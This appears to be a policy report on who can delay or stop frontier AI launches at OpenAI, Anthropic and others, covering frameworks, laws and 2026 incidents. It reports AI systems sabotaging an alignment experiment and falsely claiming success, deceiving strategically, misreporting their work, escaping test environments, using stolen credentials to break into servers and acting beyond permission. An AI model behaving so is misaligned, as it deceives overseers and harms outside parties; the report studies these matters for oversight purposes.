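Anthropic published unfavorable findings in its own launch report for Opus 4. Apollo Research had tested an early version and found that it deceived people strategically more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. Apollo advised against using that version, even inside the company. Anthropic included this advice in the report and said its own staff had made similar observations. It attributed much of the problem to the model's willingness to follow harmful instructions, which it worked to reduce before release. A written right to publish, subject only to a prompt security review, would probably protect researchers better than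 a separate reporting line.

Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in the autumn of 2026, believes he lost his job for raising safety concerns, which OpenAI denies. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as saying he had warned for months that "we're losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think". His warning is hard to classify as either launch safety or long-term alignment, because companies use such monitoring to catch misbehavior by current agents and would need it even more for systems whose work people can't check.

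### When models work alone and help with the research

An agent that works for days without supervision already poses a version of the problem that Superalignment expected to face later, since people can't check everything it does. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), recalls that early results with reasoning models in mid-2023 convinced him he would see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" in his lifetime. He adds that "we already see the shape of these systems". If he is right, researchers can study many long-term problems on current models and need fewer stand-ins for future ones.

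Launch is also a less useful boundary for agents that can do harm during training or internal use. OpenAI now requires stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training and says it needs an approach beyond its Preparedness Framework.

Models have begun to help with alignment research too. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write the dilemmas for their advice conversations, then review and rewrite the answers. The method depended heavily on these revisions: when they skipped the final rewriting, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of trials, almost as often as before training. They chose Sonnet 4 for this work because the more capable Opus 4 was more prone to the behavior they wanted to remove. They therefore needed to know how well each model behaved before using it in their research.

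A badly chosen AI assistant could seriously damage long-term alignment research. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) simulated an alignment project in which the AI research agent objected to an experiment. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs. In one, it replaced essential data with zeros and reported that the run had succeeded. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce failures, so these figures don't show how often a real agent would do this. Still, a long-term research team that gives its experiments to an agent needs to test that agent in much the same way as a team about to sell one.

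Researchers who work only on launches may never get to some alignment questions, because a company could release many more models without settling them. For example, Kutasov and colleagues call the alignment of superintelligent models an unsolved problem, and they admit that their tests can't rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action.

Combined teams could still reserve time for such questions. In the earlier example, a researcher who reserved 20 weeks a year for them could help with only five launches at six weeks each. A company that released six models that year would have to hire more people or accept less help with each launch.

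## Who may stop a launch under company rules and law

At all six companies, executives normally decide whether to launch a model, and safety staff advise them. OpenAI also has a committee outside management that can halt a release. Anthropic's rules require its board's approval only in unusual circumstances. Laws increasingly require companies to make someone responsible for dangerous capabilities, but they leave most launch decisions to the companies.

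### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Under the April 2025 version, a new frontier model goes through five steps:

1. Staff run automated tests and write up the results in a capabilities report. They test a version that seldom refuses requests, because they want to know what a determined attacker could get out of the model.
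2. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of employees, decides whether the model has probably crossed a threshold. It can also ask for slower and more thorough tests, such as laboratory studies or work by outside evaluators.
3. If the model has "High" capability, staff describe how it could cause severe harm, what protections they have planned and how much risk remains. The group can recommend a launch, more testing or stronger protections.
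4. The chief executive, or someone he chooses, makes the decision.
5. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand information, and the board can reverse it.

The Safety Advisory Group can only advise. The chief executive or his delegate appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes the group's final decisions. The chief executive or his delegate can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster" under the framework. High-capability models must have adequate protections before launch, but the chief executive decides whether to accept any remaining risk. He can therefore approve a model that the group thinks needs more protection.

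The group still has some informal power. It decides whether an ambiguous case falls under the framework, and the tests it requests can take weeks. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, so a chief executive who ignored its advice would probably have to explain why to some of his staff.

The board committee has much more authority. *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024) reports that Altman left the committee in September 2024 and that OpenAI gave the committee, which previously could only make recommendations, the power to delay launches until it was satisfied.

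OpenAI confirmed and extended this power in October 2025, in agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware over its restructuring. Directors must consider only OpenAI's mission in safety and security decisions, and the committee can require protections "up to and including halting model releases", according to Not For Private Gain. California's agreement lets the committee do this even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee could therefore stop a model over a danger that the Preparedness Framework doesn't cover, such as persuasion.

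The committee belongs to the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints every director of the business and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The committee therefore has a veto over management. The Foundation's full board, which includes Altman and a majority of independent directors, could presumably change the committee's membership, so the committee might lose its veto in a dispute with the rest of the board.

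A committee of part-time directors also has to know what to ask. Paul Christiano may help, because he is both a committee member and a non-voting observer on the business's board, according to the OpenAI Foundation. He will probably challenge management. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

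OpenAI gives safety staff more power to stop work during training than at launch. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), automated monitoring alerts the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Staff can therefore delay a training run while they are still unsure about it, but only the chief executive or the board can stop a launch over an unresolved doubt.

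### How Anthropic decides

OpenAI requires one person to approve a launch, while Anthropic requires approval from both its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its responsible scaling officer, Jared Kaplan. Either man can therefore probably delay a launch, but neither has a veto, because the board could overrule or replace him.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust cannot normally stop a launch, though it could elect directors who would. It can demand an outside review of the risk report, but the review may come too late to affect the decision. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks for comments within 30 days of receipt. By then, customers may have been using the model for weeks. The company says it will try to have outside reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, and may later require this.

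### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

These companies published less detailed decision rules in 2025. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires an "appropriate corporate governance body" to find the argument for a model's safety adequate before general release if the model reaches a critical capability level. The February 2025 version named the company's AGI Safety Council and Responsibility and Safety Council as examples of approving bodies, but Google DeepMind elsewhere describes both as advisory. If a release needs their approval, they can delay it, but the framework doesn't specify whether Google's chief executive can overrule them.

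At Meta, research and product teams assess a model, with help from reviewers in other fields. A leadership team can then ask for more tests, require more protections or approve the release. Under its own rules, Meta must not release a model above the "high" risk threshold and must stop developing one above "critical". These rules are strong, but the executives who want the launch may also decide which category the model belongs in.

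Microsoft leaves the launch decision to executive officers or their delegates. It also promised to pause development and deployment if it found a risk it couldn't sufficiently reduce. xAI makes certain people responsible for particular risks but described no separate group to review their judgment. Elon Musk presumably makes the final decision there.

| Company | Who advises | Who normally decides | Who outside management has a written right to stop a launch |
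|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or his delegate | The Foundation's safety committee, with a veto over management |
| Anthropic | Specialists and internal reviewers | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer, either of whom can probably delay | Board and trust, but only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on competitors' risks |
| Google DeepMind | Safety and responsibility staff | A corporate governance body, which can delay | Nobody named |
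| Meta | Research and product teams, with other reviewers | A leadership team | Nobody named |
| Microsoft | Staff who test the model | Executive officers or their delegates | Nobody named |
| xAI | Risk owners | Unclear; presumably Musk | Nobody named |

Under ordinary company law, a board can intervene in almost any decision, so directors still have power over a launch even when the company's rules don't name anyone who can stop it. But they have no regular point at which to block a launch, and may not hear about a disputed one until after it has happened.

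### When a competitor is less careful

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes conditions for halting. Several companies have also written exceptions for when a competitor is less careful.

OpenAI may reduce its protections if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protections. It must announce the change and keep its own protections stronger than the competitor's. The change also must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

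These conditions would prevent OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but they let the least careful company influence how far the others can relax their protections. Suppose, using invented figures, that one reckless release creates a 2% yearly chance of a catastrophe, and each further company that relaxes its protections adds 0.2 percentage points. Each company could reasonably call its own contribution small, but if five of them relaxed, the yearly chance would rise by half, to 3%.

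Google DeepMind said in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the rules might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Meta's risk thresholds have a similar effect because they depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome, and a model is less likely to do that once a competitor has released something equally dangerous.

OpenAI's framework was also incomplete for Critical capability, its highest level of danger. In April 2025 the company wrote that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached that level. In August 2026 it said it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability, and eleven days after that finding it still described the update as future work. OpenAI had already gone beyond its written rules by slowing training and tightening its controls, but outsiders had no detailed standard for judging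 whether those controls were strict enough.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, argued that the new version "isn't much of a commitment" because it generally doesn't say how confident OpenAI must be that its protections work. It also considered the new version better organized than the 2023 one and more serious about models misbehaving inside the company. A clear process doesn't help a safety team much if its members can't point to a standard that the launch would break.

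### Anthropic's abandoned pledge to pause

In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability, as GovAI explains. The pledge gave safety staff something close to a standing right to delay launches, because they could cite a rule the company had already accepted.

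Under the May 2025 version of the rule, if a model needed stronger protections that weren't ready, Anthropic could act promptly to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime. This made a complete stop less likely, but the company still had to act before carrying on.

Anthropic removed the pledge in its rewrite of February 24, 2026. One of its directors wrote that the company no longer wanted to be "tying [ourselves] to the mast", quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company argued that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models.

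Under its current policy, Anthropic promises a delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. This means a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or one that comes with a dramatic acceleration in AI progress due to automated research.

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
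- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

The most likely situation may be in between, with a careless competitor close behind. Anthropic does not promise to delay in that case. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, and added a clarification saying so in April, but this does not commit it to pausing.

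Anthropic's reasoning is plausible if its competitors would continue and its own work makes the industry safer, but Anthropic itself judges whether both are true. If Holden Karnofsky is right that the old pledge created pressure to rate models as less capable than they were, the change may make it easier for Anthropic's specialists to report a dangerous capability, because a report no longer automatically stops the company's main business. However, safety staff now have to win an argument about costs and competitors that the old rule was supposed to settle in advance.

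### Who can rewrite the rules

OpenAI's management can change the Preparedness Framework through much the same process it uses to approve a launch. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the chief executive or his delegate decides, and the board may reverse the decision. At Anthropic, the board must approve any change to the Responsible Scaling Policy. This is a better check in principle, but Anthropic had still published nine versions of the policy by July 2026, five of them that year.

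In May 2026, OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties. Executives, the Safety Advisory Group and several department heads may propose amendments, and the legal department oversees the changes. OpenAI shows material changes to the board's safety committee "for oversight", but the document doesn't require the committee's approval. The committee, which can stop a dangerous model, may therefore have less say over the rules for deciding which models are dangerous.

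The heads of safety systems and preparedness are among those who may propose changes, but that right comes with the job and is of little use while the post is vacant. Within three months, one of the two heads had left OpenAI and the other had apparently moved to narrower work.

### What the law requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has the most detailed rules on internal organization. Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following the code or by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

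Commitment 8 of that chapter asks companies to assign four responsibilities:

- **Oversight** of severe risks goes to a board committee or another suitable independent body.
- **Ownership** of those risks goes to senior managers, who can include the heads of research and product.
- **Support and monitoring** goes to at least one senior executive who does not also run research or product development.
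- **Assurance** that the system works goes to someone such as the head of internal audit, with outside checks where appropriate.

Companies must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and must not punish employees who raise concerns with the authorities.

The third responsibility is harder to assign at companies that merge safety with research. Mia Glaese runs both at OpenAI, and Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and scaling officer, so neither seems to meet the condition, though their companies may have given the European role to someone else. OpenAI's legal framework assigns oversight to the directors of its Irish subsidiary, which provides its models in the EU, but doesn't name the executive responsible for monitoring. The Irish directors might be able to refuse a European release, but a parent company can usually replace its subsidiary's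 directors.

Under the code, a signatory may proceed with a model only if it finds the severe risks acceptable, by criteria it has largely written itself. The AI Act's duties for these models began to apply in August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that breach them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. No safety team has comparable power, but the Commission would probably need strong evidence to use these powers, and much of that evidence would have to come from the company.

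California's SB 53, in effect since January 1, 2026, requires large frontier developers to describe how they review tests and protections when deciding whether to launch a model or use it extensively inside the company. They must also describe the internal governance that makes sure staff follow these procedures. The law also requires an anonymous reporting channel, with reports to officers and directors at least quarterly. It does not give a state official the power to approve or stop a launch.

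California's SB 53 requires companies to follow the frameworks they publish, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI says in its legal framework that it will not deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels unless it adds enough protection. California can enforce that commitment, but OpenAI has a lot of control over what "acceptable" means. The penalty is also small compared with what a company could earn from a major model.

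New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that brought the law much closer to California's and dropped the ban, the rule that would have affected launch decisions most directly.

The White House accord of September 29, 2026 calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. The committees' influence on launches depends on the powers each company gives them. OpenAI already has a committee that can halt a release, but one that only receives a report twice a year would have little influence on most launches.

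| Rule | Does it bind companies? | When it applies | What it means for a launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The Act does; signing the code is voluntary | Since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 | Signatories must first find the risks acceptable; the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Since January 2026 | Large developers must follow the process they have published |
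| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | From January 2027 | Similar to California's law, without the ban in the original bill |
| White House accord | No | Signed September 2026 | Depends on the powers of each company's board committee |

### How outside graders score the companies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, grades companies in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, its staff collected public documents and companies' survey answers and sorted them into 35 indicators. Eight outside experts then graded each company in six areas, including safety frameworks, governance and preparation for extreme risks. Overall, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta and xAI grades in the D range. The index did not cover Microsoft.

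These grades are weak evidence of who can stop a launch, because they combine governance with matters such as current harms and information sharing. A company could improve its grade by publishing better test results without giving anyone more authority. The experts' judgments are also partly subjective, though using several graders reduces each one's influence.

In a closer look at decision rights, Stelling and colleagues scored OpenAI much higher for its board committee than for having people who challenge management. The scores differ because OpenAI's rules let the committee halt a release, while the Safety Advisory Group, which knows the models much better, can only advise.

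Both assessments are now partly out of date. Anthropic has since dropped its pledge to pause, and OpenAI has put its safety teams under a research executive. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic's scaling officer a fairly high score when his job required him to enforce that pledge. He now has more discretion to let a launch go ahead.

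## Launches delayed, restricted or pushed through

A company's rules don't show how its leaders behave when a safety test could delay a launch. In three of the cases that have become public since 2022, OpenAI or Microsoft released a model without a review, after a rushed one, or despite a warning. Ten others, all from 2026, were delays, pauses or restrictions at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

### Models that went out anyway

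In 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on some users in India. Part of what they saw came from an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not released. The two companies had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review such models before the public used them, but Microsoft ran the test without the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo described the test to The New York Times in June 2024 and said that the board did nothing to stop a wider launch once it found out. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, but later confirmed that it had and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

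OpenAI's own directors also had trouble learning what the joint board had approved. In 2025 Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal that Sam Altman had told them in the winter of 2022 that the joint board had approved three additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner asked for evidence and found that it had approved only one.

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. According to The Washington Post, leaders had set the date in advance, staff squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into about a week, and invitations to the launch party went out before anyone knew the results. "We basically failed at the process," one anonymous employee said. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. The Wall Street Journal later reported that a fuller analysis after the launch found the model too persuasive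 by the company's own standard. OpenAI denied this. Its published report rated the persuasion risk "medium", the highest rating at which its rules then allowed a launch. The press accounts describe employees who felt hurried but don't identify anyone who formally asked for a delay and was refused.

The third case is the best documented, because OpenAI published its own account of the mistake. In late April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, and the model began to flatter users and encourage their bad ideas. Automated tests had gone well and people in a small trial had liked the new version, but some expert testers had said before launch that its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, so it had to weigh the experts' impressions against the good results. It chose to launch, which it later called "the wrong call", and began withdrawing the update within days, after users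 complained. It then promised to block launches over problems of this kind even when staff couldn't measure them precisely.

This is the only one of the three in which outsiders know that testers raised a concern before launch and the company went ahead anyway. The harm was also relatively easy to undo, because users noticed the fault almost immediately and OpenAI could restore the old version on its own servers.

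### Claude Mythos Preview and Muse

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but did not offer it to the public. Its testers had found that the model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access to about a dozen large partners and some 40 other organizations that maintain important software, so they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

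Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the restriction, so executives went further than their written rules. It is unclear whether the frontier red team asked for the restriction or executives proposed it themselves after reading the results. Nobody has reported a dispute. Safety may not have been the only reason, because a limited release also meant Anthropic didn't have to find enough computing power to serve a large, expensive model to everyone.

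Even less is known about Meta's delay of its Muse model. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg said in September 2026 that Meta had delayed Muse over safety and security concerns, and implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown. He had a reason to mention the delay, since it suggested that companies could restrain themselves. The delay may have had a more embarrassing cause, a break-in made public on August 5. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Muse broke into another company during a cybersecurity test. Meta blamed a misconfiguration that gave the model internet access during testing by an outside firm, Irregular. It is unclear what Meta's safety staff recommended before or after the break-in.

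### OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing models' hacking abilities in July 2026 when a swarm of its AI agents escaped from the test environment. They used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers and look for information they needed for their task (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's best released model, and on an unreleased model that the company has since deactivated. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI didn't learn of the attack until a week later.

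The company then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including part of the training for its next model, Astra. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), during the pause the company isolated its training systems more strictly, expanded monitoring and raised the standard of alignment it required. Smaller-scale work then continued under tighter controls. OpenAI held back some larger reinforcement learning runs for longer and restarted one of them on August 28. Some small experimental runs were still on hold in September.

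Altman explained the pause publicly on August 18. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), he wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were outstripping safety work, and he told another journalist that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". Andrew Freedman, a co-founder of Fathom, argued that even more researchers would have left without a pause. If he is right, safety staff influenced the decision because they were likely to resign, even if none of them asked for a pause. But Freedman was judging from outside the company and did not cite a specific demand.

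Astra had not taken part in the attack, but OpenAI's staff worried about it because they could not rule out that it had reached the Critical level for cyber capability. They settled the question with further tests. Astra got a perfect score on a set of known software flaws, so staff built a new set from 20 recently disclosed ones, in case the model had seen the old ones in training. While working through the new set, it also found and used two unreported flaws. The company's framework requires stronger protections for a model this capable, during development and before release.

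A spokesperson told Forlini that Astra was some weeks late "because everything was paused after Hugging Face", and because OpenAI then took extra time over the launch. Both the incident and the test results therefore delayed it, but it's impossible to say how much each contributed. The model came out on September 3, when OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it a "generational leap", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

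OpenAI at first limited Astra's advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, including the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure. For other customers, it trained the model to refuse more requests. In a test that used tricks to get forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. In another test, modeled on the Hugging Face attack and run without the usual protections, Sol tried to reach forbidden targets in 56% of trials and Astra never did. Both sets of figures come from OpenAI. The restriction also fitted OpenAI's business plans, because the company regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, according to Forlini.

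OpenAI introduced an alignment test that can block Astra and similar models from being used inside the company. This should help with dangers that arise before launch, but its value depends on who sets the pass mark and whether an executive can waive the test.

A second training pause came in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut off internet access and had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed, and training resumed on October 1. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* links the pause to a different disclosure, that agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorization.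 In both accounts, OpenAI paused after an incident had already occurred. OpenAI later said the pause had significantly hurt its competitive position, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026).

### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October. On September 28 it dropped the release because of safety concerns its researchers had raised during internal testing, as Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. The model was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to go ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools or services when that might be unsafe.

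Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authority and stopping it from giving up whenever it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra had become better at persisting but worse at staying within its authority. Staff could easily have missed this fault if they had measured only how many tasks the model completed.

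It is the clearest known case of safety findings stopping a scheduled launch at a large AI company. It is still unclear whether the researchers asked OpenAI to cancel the release or only reported their results. It is also unclear who made the decision, which under the company's rules belonged to Altman or his delegate unless the board's safety committee stepped in.

The timing probably helped the researchers. OpenAI had paused training only the week before, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, so a launch followed by another incident would have been very embarrassing. OpenAI also still had the earlier Astra to sell and expected its next models to be more capable, which made this one easier to give up. It had launched GPT-5.6 in July despite the model's worrying misaligned behavior, so its standard seems to have risen over the summer. Outsiders can't easily check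 how far, because OpenAI has released little about the tests. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor at City St George's, University of London, told the Science Media Centre that the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

### Anthropic's pauses, August to November

According to Axios, Anthropic said in mid-August that it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. On August 31 it disclosed narrower pauses. It had halted cyber tests by outside firms, and had stopped using its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

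The first of these steps was a response to the break-ins by Claude models during tests, and the second probably was too. Anthropic's staff deserve some credit for searching 141,000 test runs and finding the break-ins, but they looked only after OpenAI's incident.

On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that disclosed three more delays. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) treats them as one, but Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* separates the paused releases from a six-week delay in training:

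- Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, were not good enough for more capable models.
- It limited employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.
- It moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, and used the extra six weeks to shift technical staff to safety and security work.

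The first delay seems to have resulted from a safety test. Amodei wrote that "we found they were not yet at the standard" required, but he did not say whether the people who tested the classifiers had asked for a delay or only reported a number. He called the training delay proactive and said no incident had caused it. He also said he could extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

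Anthropic had first sold shares to the public on November 19, so its new investors were watching closely when it announced the delays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its commercial lead to act on its mission. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that it sometimes does so, but adds that at other times it is forced to, in ways that aren't obvious. Amodei also wanted other companies and Congress to accept limits on AI development, and his proposal was more persuasive because Anthropic had already slowed down. The delays were still real, but this helps explain why he publicized them.

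### What caused the stops

Outsiders don't have a reliable account of who made the final decision in any of the ten cases. They usually know only the company's stated reason and who explained it.

| Decision in 2026 | Reported cause | Where the account comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic limits Claude Mythos Preview | Staff tests of its hacking ability | The company |
| Meta delays Muse | Unspecified safety and security concerns | Zuckerberg |
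| OpenAI pauses training in the summer | The Hugging Face incident | The company, including Altman |
| OpenAI delays and restricts Astra | The same incident and staff tests | The company |
| Anthropic pauses outside cyber tests and some training environments | Break-ins during tests | The company |
| OpenAI pauses training in September | Agents exceeding their limits | The company and press |
| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra | Concerns that researchers raised after tests | Press, then the company |
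| Anthropic pauses general releases | Inadequate misuse classifiers | Amodei |
| Anthropic limits internal use of a model | A need for more testing and monitoring | Amodei |
| Anthropic delays pre-training | Precaution | Amodei |

Incidents were the main cause of OpenAI's two training pauses and the pauses Anthropic disclosed in August. An incident also contributed to the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra and may have contributed to Muse's. Safety tests seem to have been the main cause of the decisions on Mythos Preview, Astra and Anthropic's paused releases, and they probably also influenced the limit on internal use. The pre-training delay seems to have been the chief executive's own choice. No government is known to have ordered any of these measures, although OpenAI and Anthropic were both dealing with a voluntary federal review process whose details were not public.

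GPT-6.1 Astra is the only clear case in which safety staff are known to have objected before a scheduled launch and the company then stopped it. Safety staff are not known to have stopped any launch that the chief executive still wanted.

OpenAI's board committee may have done so with one of the two delays that Zico Kolter said it had formally requested, but it is unclear which models he meant or whether Altman objected.

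The dates suggest that incidents can give safety staff more influence without changing their formal rights. OpenAI's best-known hurried launches came before July 2026, and its longest run of delays came after, when its leaders had just seen what could happen when a warning was ignored or misunderstood. Another explanation is that the models had become more dangerous, which would cause more delays whoever was in charge. Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview fits that explanation, since it came three months before the Hugging Face attack. The two explanations could both be true, because more capable models make incidents more likely and more serious.

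### Quiet vetoes and quiet overrulings

The known cases are a poor guide to how often safety staff win disputes over launches. Outsiders may never learn that a safety researcher persuaded an executive to postpone an unannounced launch, because they did not know the original date. They may also never learn that an executive overruled a researcher, especially if the researcher stays at the company and nothing goes wrong.

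Publicly known cases are a poor guide to how often safety staff prevail, as an invented example shows. Suppose the safety staff at each of two companies object to 40 launches. Leaders at the first company stop 30 of the launches and overrule the other 10 objections. Leaders at the second stop 12 and overrule 28. The first company announces 6 of its 30 stopped launches, and 5 of its 10 overrulings leak. The second announces 6 of its 12 stopped launches and keeps its staff quiet, so only 5 of its 28 overrulings leak. The public sees 6 stopped launches and 5 overrulings at each company, although safety staff prevailed 75% of the time at the first and 30% at the second.

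Companies have good reason to announce that they halted a launch when they want to impress regulators or explain a late product. They can also describe a delay as a safety measure when the model wasn't ready. When a company overrules its safety team, the public usually learns of it from former employees, who may be angry or may know only part of the story. This can take more than a year, as it did between Microsoft's test in India and Kokotajlo's account of it.

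Even incidents with outside victims can stay hidden for months. According to KTVU, Google disclosed in September 2026 that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, but only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it. An internal argument that harmed nobody would be far easier to keep secret.

OpenAI's disputed firing of three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026 may make it harder to learn about such arguments. Security officers had asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages with an outside safety researcher, according to a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. The three said they feared that the way OpenAI talked about their dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly, the Associated Press reported. If they are right, fewer cases of safety staff being overruled will leak, and the company's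 public record could look better even if its decisions don't change.

Outside evaluators see more than the public but can't always publish what they see. METR, whose researchers worked inside OpenAI during a pilot, said that the company had redacted some of the findings METR could share.

Decisions about models that a company never releases are probably the hardest for outsiders to see. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, which relays an Axios report based on accounts from more than two dozen people, describes unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic that are far more capable than the public ones. Some employees wanted their companies to stop training new models, and some feared that executives would put commercial interests first. A company can use such a model internally for months without setting a launch date, so the public won't see a rushed or delayed launch, whether or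 not safety staff succeed in their objections.

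## Promised and delivered computing power, staff and testing time

Safety staff need evidence that a model is dangerous before they can object to its launch. Finding that evidence takes computing power, engineers and time, and executives decide how much of each a safety team gets. In the best-known promise of such resources, OpenAI said in July 2023 that it would devote a fifth of its computing power to controlling AI systems much smarter than people.

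### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) contains two versions of the promise. It first said the company was starting a new team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". It later said OpenAI would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the whole problem of aligning superintelligent systems. OpenAI called the Superalignment team its chief bet in basic research but expected many other teams to contribute.

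The promised amount was therefore fixed at a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and would not grow as OpenAI bought more. OpenAI could also count work by other teams towards the promise.

Some press reports made the promise sound more generous than it was. The South China Morning Post wrote that OpenAI would dedicate 20% of the compute "it has secured over the next four years". That leaves out "to date", so a reader could easily take it to mean a fifth of all the compute OpenAI would secure until 2027. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* later said the team had been promised 20% of the company's total compute. Even Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

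### Requests that managers refused

Leike resigned ten months later. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and that its research was getting harder to do. According to Transformer, he had "reached a breaking point" with OpenAI's leaders and wanted OpenAI to become a "safety-first AGI company".

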